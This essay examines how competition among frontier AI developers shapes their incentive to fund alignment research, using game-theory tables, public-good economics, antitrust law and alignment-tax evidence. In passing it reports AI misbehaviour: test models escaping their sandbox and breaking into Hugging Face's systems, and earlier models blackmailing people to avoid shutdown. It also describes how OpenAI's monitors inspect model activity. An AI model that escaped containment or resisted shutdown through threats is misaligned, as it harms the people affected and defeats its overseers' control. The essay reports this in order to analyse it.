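# Does a developer's competitive position affect its incentive to invest in alignment research before superhuman AI exists?

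## What the question asks

Frontier developers are companies building AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend, including systems more capable than people. It takes money, staff and computing power that a developer could use to get ahead of its rivals, and the systems that would need it most do not exist yet. Economists and AI researchers have modelled this kind of competition since at least the mid-2010s. They disagree about whether a developer that is ahead has more or less reason to invest in alignment research than one that is behind.

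The definition in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers both the organisations with the most computing power and those with less that still compete in capability, such as the leading Chinese companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, believes five US-based developers had the most computing power in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four.

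### Why stronger systems may need new methods

Developers now shape a model's behaviour largely through feedback. People, or models used in their place, rate its answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one that looks good. Once a system's work goes beyond what they understand, training may reward convincing mistakes. This difficulty is usually called the superalignment problem, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes as the risk that people will be unable to supervise or evaluate a system far more capable than themselves.

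*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes two ways around this problem. One is to train a system on tasks that people can check and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to tasks they cannot check. The other, scalable oversight, improves the supervision, for example by breaking a task that is hard to check into parts that are easier to check. Both remain open research problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, there was no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, states in its research agenda that no known technical mitigation is reliable past AGI (AI that matches people across most kinds of work).

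### Three decisions

A developer worried about all this can do at least three things. It can fund alignment research. It can put safety effort into its own system, meaning precautions such as testing, monitoring and safeguards. Or it can show restraint by developing or releasing the system more slowly than it could.

Asking only whether a lab has become "safer" can miss opposite changes in its alignment research, safety effort and restraint. An invented lab, Alder, has 60 people on alignment research and 40 testing and monitoring its own models, and it releases a new model every six months. In the first year, it moves 20 of the testers to long-range research on supervising systems stronger than any it has built. This increases its alignment research but reduces its safety effort. In the second year, it delays a release by three months and covers the lost revenue by cutting the research team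 from 80 to 50, so its restraint rises while its alignment research falls. In the third year, it triples its testing staff and builds a much better monitor, which increases its safety effort, but it then shows less restraint because it feels confident enough to release every four months.

Competition may affect each decision differently, because the decisions differ in who benefits and when. Safety effort protects the product on sale and can benefit the developer within months. The benefits of alignment research may come years later and go partly to other companies. Restraint immediately gives rivals time to catch up.

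Much of the literature does not separate alignment research from testing and restraint. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines how competition affects "responsible development", which includes testing a system, being willing to delay or abandon it and, in some cases, doing technical research to make it reliably safe. Its main argument is that racing makes speed more valuable and so draws resources away from everything else. That may well hold for all three, but evidence that a company rushed a release bears only on restraint. The company may have increased its research budget at the same time.

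### Four senses of competitive position

"Ahead" is just as ambiguous. It can refer to a developer's rank, the size of its lead, its resources, or the number of rivals it faces. These measures can diverge widely, as they did for Anthropic in November 2026.

One measure of a developer's competitive position is the rank of its models, which varies with the date, the ranking method and the subject tested. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third. Google had led the same index in the first week of that month, as Souissi reported in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (2026). In blind votes by users of the website Arena from 16 to 22 November, Google held the top three places, Meta came fourth and Claude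 Fable 5.2 came seventh, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* showed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led overall and in mathematics while trailing an Anthropic model in software engineering.

A lead is the gap between first and second, in capability or in time. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 on 9 November, against a previous high of 169. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points equals a little over four months of progress. That lead lasted about a week, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which tied Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 on a scoreboard in the commentator's newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The four-month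 estimate uses the average pace of the whole frontier, but a rival with its next model nearly ready can catch up far sooner. Published scores can also miss the real gap. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) noted that the leading developers hold back stronger models, including some they consider too sensitive to release.

For resources, computing power is a fair proxy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures it in equivalents of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The median estimates for December 2025 were:

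| Developer | Computing power in use (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |

The estimates are very uncertain (Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million), but Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in computing power. Eleven months later, Anthropic had the top-ranked model on two indexes. It had also been spending heavily to close the gap, including nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Meta had nearly as much computing power as Anthropic, but in August 2026 one of its employees told Axios that the company still felt behind in model performance.

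Sources disagree on the number of rivals. Parekh called the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later, in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Pejic (2026) also counted two, but named Anthropic and Google and described OpenAI as being in financial trouble. Epoch AI's list by computing power has five companies, and adding the Chinese companies makes it longer. The rivals are also not fully independent, since SpaceX rents computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

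### Externalities, incentives and equilibrium

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party whose decision caused it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders because they do not bear all of it. The problem gets worse as the possible harm grows, since no company can pay out more than it owns. However, a developer would bear some of the harm from a disaster that hit most of the population, because the disaster would hit the developer and its customers too.

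In economics, an incentive is the difference a choice makes to the chooser's own payoff. It differs from motive, which is what the chooser cares about, and from ability, which is what the chooser can afford. A lab's founders may fear losing control of AI and have billions to spend, yet gain little from adding another research team if a rival is about to publish the same result. Motive still affects the payoff, because a lab that cares about outsiders counts some of their losses as its own. Askell and colleagues mostly assume that companies seek only profit, but they treat this as a worst case and say they do not find it plausible.

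A table can show how two labs' payoffs depend on each other's choices. Suppose labs A and B each start with a payoff of 10. Funding an alignment research programme lowers a lab's own payoff by 4, through money spent and time lost. Each programme also reduces the danger from future systems for everyone, which is worth 3 to each lab. (How freely this benefit spreads in practice depends on whether alignment research is a public good, meaning that one party's use leaves no less for others and that no one can be kept from using it.) Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

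| | B funds | B does not fund |
|---|---|---|
| A funds | 12, 12 | 9, 13 |
| A does not fund | 13, 9 | 10, 10 |

If A expects B to fund, A gets 12 by funding and 13 by not funding. If A expects B not to fund, A gets 9 by funding and 10 by not funding. A does better by not funding in both cases, and so does B, so both end up with 10. This is the table's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Both labs would prefer the 12 they would each get if both funded. They don't reach it because of an externality, since each lab's programme gives the other lab a benefit of 3 that the lab paying for it has no reason to count.

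Trust does not help here. Askell and colleagues write the condition for cooperating in terms of *p*, the probability that the other side cooperates. With these numbers, A should fund if

12*p* + 9(1 − *p*) > 13*p* + 10(1 − *p*)

and the left side is always exactly 1 short. It would be different if the two programmes worked better together. Add 2 to each lab's payoff when both fund, making that cell 14, 14, and A should fund whenever *p* is above one half. There are then two equilibria, one where both fund and one where neither does, and which of them the labs reach depends on what each expects of the other. Askell and colleagues also warn that one-shot tables like these lean towards pessimism, because companies that meet again and again can reward cooperation and punish its absence.

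Competitive position affects a developer's incentive to fund alignment research by changing the payoffs. If A in the first table is the leader and expects to be the first to run a dangerous system, each programme might be worth 5 to it instead of 3. A then gets 11 by funding alone, against 10 if nobody funds, and 16 by funding alongside B, against 15 if only B funds. So A funds whatever B does. B's incentives have not changed, so it still does not fund, and it gets 13 while A gets 11. But being in front could instead make lost time more harmful to A, raising its cost of funding from 4 to 6 while the benefit stays at 3. A would then get only 7 by funding alone, so it would have even less reason to fund than in the original table.

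### The rival hypotheses

Both versions of that story are plausible, and there are similar stories about laggards. The main candidates are these:

1. Leaders invest more, because they have slack and more at stake. A developer with a long lead can give up a few months and still be first, and it is the likeliest to be running the first system that people cannot supervise. Askell and colleagues note that a wider gap gives a front-runner less reason to trade safety for speed. That is a point about safety effort and restraint, and it takes a further step to reach research budgets.
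2. Leaders invest less, because they have a lead to protect. Researchers and chips assigned to alignment are not working on the next model, and a narrow lead can vanish in days. A very secure leader might slacken for another reason: if it could shut out all later competitors, it would lose some of the market's pressure to behave responsibly, though not all.
3. Laggards cut corners to catch up. If an aligned system costs more or arrives later than an unaligned one (the alignment tax), skipping the work is a way to gain ground. Rivals who see their own rank slipping may then do the same.
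4. Laggards invest in safety to stand out. A developer that cannot offer the most capable model may try to offer the most trustworthy one. This needs customers who can tell the difference, and Askell and colleagues doubt that most buyers can judge the safety of a complex model.
5. Position matters little beside mission, money and law. Drug companies also gain from being first to market, and yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make those companies bear more of the cost of failure.

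Changes in developers' spending over time are more informative than a comparison at one moment, which cannot settle the question because the first and third hypotheses both predict that leaders outspend laggards, and the second and fourth both predict the reverse. If slack drives spending, a leader should spend more as its lead widens. If corner-cutting does, a developer that falls behind should spend less. Under the fifth hypothesis, neither developer's spending should change much. Rank itself seems unlikely to be the cause, because in the autumn of 2026 it was changing within weeks, faster than anyone can build up or wind down a research team. Resources, and the lead a developer expects to have in a year or two, change slowly enough to affect a budget.

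## Is alignment research a public good?

The hypotheses above compare one developer's spending with another's. If alignment research is a public good, every developer may spend too little, whoever is ahead, because each can wait for the others to pay for it.

A good is rival if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from an Oxford-led group, gives examples of the four combinations. An oil reserve is rival and excludable, so it is a private good. Satellite networks are excludable but not rival (a club good), and ocean fish are rival but not excludable (a common good). A stable climate is neither rival nor excludable, so it is a public good.

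The work that people call alignment or safety falls under several of these headings:

| Item | Does one developer's use leave less for others? | Can its owner keep others out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published training method | No | No | Public |
| An unpublished technique | No | Yes, until it leaks | Club |
| Safety data, such as records of attempted misuse | Mostly no | Yes | Club |
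| An interpretability tool (software for examining a model's inner workings) | No, though running it takes chips and staff | Only before release | Club, then public |
| The safety training of one model | It works only in that model | Yes | Private, as between developers |
| A lower risk of catastrophe | No | No | Public |

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training systems on human ratings, and developers across the industry now use methods derived from it. Nobody can withdraw the published method, and one developer's use of it doesn't make it less useful to others. Safety data is less clearly a public good, because a set of hidden test questions becomes less useful once any developer has trained a model on it.

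The inputs to alignment research are private goods. Blomquist and colleagues point out that computing power, funding and specialist staff are all rival and excludable. A researcher who joins one lab's alignment team is unavailable to every other lab.

### Knowledge and risk reduction

Research produces knowledge, which lowers the risk only when somebody uses it. Suppose Alder, the invented lab from earlier, finds a way to detect when a model is deceiving its supervisors and keeps the technique secret. Its rivals can't use the technique, but they are safer if it stops one of Alder's systems from escaping control. The knowledge is therefore a club good, while the lower risk is a public good. If Alder then publishes the technique but nobody else adopts it because it makes models slower, the knowledge becomes a public good without reducing the risk any further.

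The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962 why markets tend to produce too little research of any kind. Using an idea a second time costs nothing, so the ideal price for an existing idea is zero, but at that price nobody recovers the cost of finding it. Ideas are also hard to sell, since a buyer can't judge an idea before hearing it and has no need to pay afterwards. Part of the value therefore goes to others who did not pay, and a profit-seeking company ignores that part when it sets its research budget.

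Alignment research is unusual because a lab gets some benefit when rivals use its findings, whereas a drug company whose discovery leaks loses sales and gets nothing in return. If a rival uses Alder's leaked method, the rival's next system is less likely to cause a disaster that would also hit Alder. A lab may therefore want its rivals to copy its work.

How much a developer wants to keep its alignment research secret depends on what else the research is useful for. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which advances in safety also make systems more capable or need capable systems to work. They class monitoring tools and testing protocols as clearly separable from capability work, but scalable oversight and technical alignment research as closely tied to it. If they are right, developers have the most commercial reason to keep secret the research needed for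 superhuman systems.

### The free-rider argument

Free riding means spending less on a shared benefit because others' spending provides it. Applied to alignment research, the argument has four premises:

1. Shared harm: a catastrophe caused by one developer's system would hurt all of them.
2. Spillover: each developer's research also lowers the risk from the others' systems.
3. Private cost: the developer that does the research pays for all of it.
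4. No binding agreement: developers cannot commit one another to pay.

If all four hold, developers are in much the same position as labs A and B in the earlier table. They spend less in total than they would if they decided together, though they may still spend something.

Shared harm is most plausible for the worst outcomes. If a system permanently escaped human control, its developer's rivals would suffer along with everyone else. Smaller failures mostly hurt the developer responsible, which may lose customers to its rivals. Developers therefore have commercial reasons to prevent these smaller failures, and the public-good argument applies mainly to research on much more powerful systems.

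Alignment research by one developer benefits others, but only partly. Blomquist and colleagues argue that even results a company restricts for a while tend to influence the whole field, where researchers often post papers and release code. They also note that the expertise to apply such results is concentrated in a few institutions. Papers rarely include all the failed attempts or convey the practical sense of when a method is about to break, so a lagging developer that has disbanded its alignment team may be unable to use what the leader publishes. Economists call the ability to use outside research absorptive capacity, and even a developer determined to free ride has a reason to employ some researchers to maintain it.

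The private cost of alignment research is probably overstated, because publishing may attract researchers who want credit for their work, and a reputation for careful research may reassure customers and regulators. The size of these benefits is unclear, and developers presumably earn them for work that outsiders notice, which is not always the most useful. Blomquist and colleagues worry that treating safety as a public good might discourage companies from investing in it, since others would expect them to give the results away.

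The premise about agreements looks the weakest, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and they can sign contracts. But they have no contract that sets each one's alignment budget, and one would be hard to enforce because a company could relabel product work as alignment research. Blomquist and colleagues warn of a similar practice, "safety-washing", in which developers describe capability advances in the language of safety.

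### A worked example

Suppose three labs face a 20% chance of a catastrophe from future systems, and alignment research lowers it. If they spend *X* billion dollars between them, the probability becomes

0.2 · exp(−0.5*X*)

Each extra $1 billion then removes about 39% of the remaining risk, whichever lab spends it. The numbers are invented.

A lab that would lose *S* billion dollars in a catastrophe has an expected loss of *S* times that probability. One more dollar of research reduces the loss by 0.1*S* · exp(−0.5*X*) dollars. The lab keeps spending until this gain falls to one dollar, which happens when

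*X* = 2 ln(0.1*S*)

If three equal labs each have $100 billion at stake, they stop adding to alignment spending when their total reaches 2 ln 10, or about $4.6 billion. They might each pay about $1.5 billion, or one might pay the full amount. In either case, no lab would gain by changing only its own spending.

If one lab has a stake of $200 billion and the others have $50 billion each, the largest lab wants total spending of about $6.0 billion, while each small lab wants only $3.2 billion. The largest lab pays the whole $6.0 billion. The small labs pay nothing because they already have more protection than they would buy for themselves.

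If the three labs decided together, they would count the full $300 billion they have at stake and spend about $6.8 billion. People outside the industry would lose far more. If their losses were $9.7 trillion, the total at stake would be $10 trillion, and the best amount to spend would rise to $13.8 billion.

| Who decides, and what they count | Total spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal labs, separately | $4.6 billion | 2% |
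| One large and two small labs, separately | $6.0 billion | 1% |
| All three labs together | $6.8 billion | 0.67% |
| Everyone, including outsiders | $13.8 billion | 0.02% |

If the equal labs act together, they spend $2.2 billion more, which cuts the risk by two thirds. But spending is still $7 billion too low, because the labs count only their own losses. Motive can affect spending more than cooperation does. A single lab with $100 billion at stake that counted 5% of outsiders' losses as its own would want to spend $8.1 billion, more than three purely self-interested labs would spend together.

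The unequal case matches an argument in economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson called a group "privileged" if some member gains enough from a shared good to provide it alone, and observed that small members then tend to exploit the large one. In the example, research costs and expected losses total 4% of the largest lab's stake but only 1% of each small lab's. Blomquist and colleagues apply Olson's idea to governments, suggesting that a great power might provide AI safety for its own reasons, but that great powers acting without coordination could still fuel a race.

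This supports the hypothesis that leaders invest more, but only where the leader also has the most to lose. Google has a huge search and advertising business at stake, so it could be Olson's large member even when its models rank third. Being ahead can also raise the cost of research. If every dollar spent on alignment cost the largest lab another dollar in lost ground, it would spend $4.6 billion instead of $6.0 billion, and the small labs would still spend nothing. Private returns would increase spending. If half of each dollar came back through hiring and reputation, the three equal labs would spend $6.0 billion instead of $4.6 billion.

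### When one lab's spending is enough

In the example, protection depends on everyone's combined spending, but this is not true of all shared protection. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared this "summation" case with two others. If each landowner on an island builds the sea wall along one stretch of coast, the island's protection depends on the lowest stretch, so the wall is a "weakest-link" good. If several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile, only the most accurate shot matters, so the defence is a "best-shot" good.

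Finding an alignment method is close to a best-shot public good. If one lab works out how to supervise systems stronger than people and publishes the answer, the other labs' failures don't matter. Dividing the money among many programmes is then wasteful. If only the best programme counted, three separate programmes of $1.5 billion each would leave a risk of about 9%, while one programme with the whole $4.6 billion would leave 2%. Several programmes may still be worthwhile when nobody knows which approach will work.

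Using the method is closer to a weakest-link good, at least if any frontier system could cause the catastrophe. Suppose each lab pays for its own protection, and the risk depends only on the lowest amount any lab spends. If the labs have stakes of $200 billion, $50 billion and $50 billion, none would spend more than $3.2 billion, because that is the most the smaller labs would pay. Total spending could reach $9.7 billion, compared with $6.0 billion in the original example, yet the risk would be 4% instead of 1%. If each lab then spent one more dollar, the total cost would be $3 and the benefit to the largest lab alone would be $4. The largest lab would gain by paying for its rivals' extra precautions, provided they did not cut their own spending in response.

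A leader's research is therefore enough when the other labs can easily adopt the results. If adoption delays them by months, the least careful lab may decide the outcome, however much the leader has invested. That gives a leader that fears careless rivals a particular reason to fund research that lowers the alignment tax. The weakest-link view could be wrong if the first aligned superhuman system could protect people from everyone else's failures. Race models also differ on whose safety matters, and one of them includes the losers' safety as well as the winner's.

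### Paying together

The usual remedy for free riding is to share the cost, as nuclear power and oil companies do through industry research bodies. In the worked example, the gain from sharing depends heavily on how equal the labs are. For three equal labs, research spending plus expected losses falls from $10.6 billion when they act separately to $8.8 billion when they act together. For the unequal labs, the total falls only from $9.0 billion to $8.8 billion, because the largest lab was already paying for most of the protection they needed.

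The unequal labs would also find it harder to agree. If they split the joint cost in proportion to their stakes, each small lab would pay $1.1 billion and end up worse off than when it paid nothing. Similar labs in a close race would gain much more from pooling, although they may also be the least willing to help one another.

Developers already do some joint work. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Its AI Safety Fund supports independent research, and its members have a voluntary information-sharing arrangement. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. This cross-testing is mainly safety effort, but Felstead lists other options that would be closer to joint alignment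 research, such as exchanging alignment methods and pooling computing power.

Governments can also fund alignment research, and they have a reason to count the losses of people outside the industry. But a grant may replace private spending. If a government gave $3 billion to alignment research in the equal-stakes example, the labs would cut their own spending from $4.6 billion to $1.6 billion, leaving the total at $4.6 billion. Real labs would probably cut back less, since they need their own researchers to make use of outside results. Matching each lab's spending dollar for dollar would raise the total to $6.0 billion in the same example, because it halves the price of research to the lab.

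### Whether antitrust law deters joint research

Antitrust law doesn't stop a lab from funding and publishing alignment research on its own, but it can restrict what labs agree to do together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on such agreements, prohibits those "in restraint of trade". Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms.

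Felstead shows that antitrust risk depends heavily on the form of an agreement by comparing four versions of a plan for labs to pause when a model fails a test of dangerous capabilities. A lab that pauses on its own runs little legal risk, while a contract to pause together could count as an illegal limit on output. If the labs used a shared independent auditor, a court might judge the arrangement under the rule of reason. Obeying a law that required the pause would not violate antitrust rules.

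American antitrust law is much harder on joint restraint than on joint alignment research. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act places qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses rather than triple that amount. The act does not cover agreements that restrict output.

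Fear of a lawsuit may still deter lawful collaboration. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies opened an inquiry into possible replacements on 23 February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' worries as a central reason they don't cooperate more. It also reports that official advice on a proposal can take months.

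The most specific evidence in that article is about distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs to copy its abilities, rather than alignment research. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation. His testimony shows that such concerns can prevent a conversation that all the companies want to have, but not that they have prevented joint alignment research. The article also acknowledges that rivalry may limit cooperation. Its writers had an interest in the matter because they had advised the sponsors of a bill to create an antitrust exemption.

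Developers disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption to coordinate on safety. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for antitrust permission for rivals to coordinate a slower pace. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). OpenAI held that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google needed no exemption, according to IT之家's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026). The three companies have since gone ahead with plans for a joint standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

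The legal risk is real, though. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case in which four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI development. The plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Official guidance would not stop private suits like this one, but these plaintiffs are suing over the alleged agreement to slow development, not over shared research.

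Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, opposed a special exemption but saw value in official guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Provides Comprehensive Analysis of Competitor Collaborations to FTC and DOJ* goes further, urging the agencies to offer no safe harbours and to stop suggesting that enforcement deters useful collaboration.

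The bill that the Just Security writers support is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would protect companies that share information, staff or hardware to deal with certain AI risks, including the loss of human ability to oversee or shut down a system. It would also protect coordinated delays if the companies notified the Justice Department first. Two labs pooling chips to study how to supervise stronger models could plausibly qualify. But they would have to prove that reducing the risk was their "exclusive purpose", with at most an insubstantial part of the work serving any other. That could be difficult for scalable oversight and other alignment research that also improves a lab's products.

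## Is alignment work a competitive cost or a selling point?

Alignment research can pay for itself if it improves a product, even when no rival spends anything on it, but it may drive customers to a rival that skips it if it makes the product slower, more expensive or less capable. There is evidence for both effects, and the balance depends on the kind of work and which developer does it.

### The alignment tax

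The alignment tax is the lost performance, extra development cost or delay in deployment of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and now leads it at Anthropic, separates these three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* and includes both computing power and staff in development costs.

The figures in this table are for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The total cost and delay are Leike's estimates, and he calls the cost estimate a rough guess.

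| Part of the tax | What it includes | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Extra training, and extra computing while the model runs | Training took under 2% of the computing used for GPT-3 |
| Staff | Researchers, engineers and paid raters | Together with compute, perhaps 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost |
| Delay | Time from a raw model to one fit for release | About nine months, later cut to three |
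| Lost performance | Lower test scores or refusals of harmless requests | Lower scores on some reading and translation tests, mostly recovered |

A loss in performance can be measured by the extra compute needed to make up for it. For example, if an aligned model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match an unaligned one, Leike counts that as a 100% tax.

Staff costs and delay affect leaders and laggards differently. Leike thinks that aligning a model ten times larger would take about the same effort, which would make staff costs largely fixed and so easier for a developer with more revenue to bear. Delay matters most to a developer with a narrow lead, which could lose first place by spending three months on work that its rival skips. The harm depends on how valuable it is to be first, and Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that later entrants often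 do better because they can learn from the front-runner.

A developer whose customers can easily switch risks losing them if alignment work makes its product perform worse. Leike suggests that even a 10% performance loss, or "alignment tax", might be prohibitive in a competitive market. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and those two rivals were more widely adopted, though Leike points out that the products also differed in other ways.

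### How large the tax has been

Researchers at Anthropic tested a simple alignment method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Before each task, they showed a model fourteen sample conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. They reported that this made small models worse at writing code but made their two largest models better at it. Models of all sizes did slightly worse on a word-prediction test. A few months later, OpenAI reported that InstructGPT's scores fell on several public tests, and that mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back into training recovered most of the loss.

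The tax reappeared in reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that safety training could restore safe behaviour in these models but lowered their reasoning ability. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), newer methods reduced this loss but left a slight drawback. Other results are more favourable. *QA-LIGN* (2025) reports safety gains with virtually no loss of core abilities, and its method raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by about 4%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding synthetic text to the data a model first learns from had only a marginal effect on its general abilities. Researchers are still trying to remove the tax, and *SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026) offers another training method meant to improve safety without weakening reasoning.

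Test scores can miss losses that customers notice. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) therefore measures how much less useful a model becomes on harmless requests and compares the loss across languages.

Present alignment methods seem to reduce performance only slightly, and a developer in any competitive position could probably accept that loss. But nobody knows how much a method that could control superhuman systems would reduce performance, because no such method exists yet.

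A high alignment tax would matter less for AI systems that do alignment research inside a lab, since they don't compete for customers. In Leike's example, this research would cost 1% of the next model's development budget. Even if using aligned systems added 1,000% to that cost, the total would be only 11% of the budget.

### OpenAI's 20% overhead

The clearest recent figure for the overhead of alignment work is for monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, estimates this overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, meaning the compute used to run the models rather than train them. Detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's full sequence of actions. OpenAI had expanded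 its monitoring and paused some training after an incident in July 2026, when models being tested for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code.

OpenAI's monitoring adds a fifth to the computing power used for the work it monitors, which is mainly training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. If that work took up 30% of the company's computing, monitoring would add 6% to the total.

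The overhead is also safety effort rather than alignment research, because it goes toward monitoring OpenAI's own systems. The same post says OpenAI is investing "aggressively" in alignment research but gives no figure.

*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring. The company therefore has to accept lower profits or do less of something else. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who put the computing cost of investigating the breach at $4 million to $15 million. That is little for a company of OpenAI's size, and the delays to its research were probably more expensive. A developer with plenty of chips can absorb such costs more easily than one that has to cancel experiments, so a developer's resources matter more here than its rank among competitors.

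### The case that competition rewards alignment

Alignment can also make a product much better. A raw language model continues the text it is given, which is often not what the user wants. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. OpenAI's researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks, aligning existing models was a better use of money at the time than training larger ones.

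Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has given developers powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. His main evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations designed to draw out deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour. A separate model then scores the results. Over 2025, misalignment scores fell for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI even as the models became more capable.

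Rinehart draws on Leike's *Alignment is not solved*, which describes how Anthropic addressed earlier models' willingness to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. After Anthropic added some training data aimed at this kind of behaviour, its rate fell to almost zero. Rinehart also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that societies discover what is safe by trying things and correcting mistakes. If Wildavsky is right, the developer with the most users has an advantage because it sees the most failures.

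The audit scores show that alignment improved during intense competition, but not that competition caused the improvement. Developers also had staff who cared about alignment and better models to help with the work. Rinehart himself calls xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, "a different story altogether", although it faced the same market. Competition alone may not be enough to improve alignment, though one company is weak evidence.

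Rinehart adds that the trend may not continue with much more capable models. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that more capable models have been more aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes.

### A model of who pays for safety

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how much profit-seeking companies would spend on safety when one AI provider serves several competing businesses. In his example, travel agencies use a chatbot that lowers their costs but may give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. If it does, the agency may be fined or its reputation may suffer.

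The companies make their choices in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model, which benefits every client.
2. Each client bargains with the provider over its fee.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The clients decide how much to sell, and this determines their prices.

Each company looks ahead to the later steps. A client's cost for each unit it sells is

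*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

where *n* is the provider's safety training and *k* is the client's own. The exponent *ρ* is below 1 because the provider's general training is less relevant to the client's particular tasks. More training reduces the accident costs represented by *b*, at a speed that depends on *β*, while *a* is the cost that would remain with perfect training.

Competition gives each client an extra reason to reduce this cost. An agency with a safer chatbot can sell more, partly by taking bookings from its rivals. Those bookings are a gain for the agency but not for the agencies as a group, so the clients spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. In Tsoy's model, a client values a cost reduction more highly than the industry does by a factor of

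(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*)

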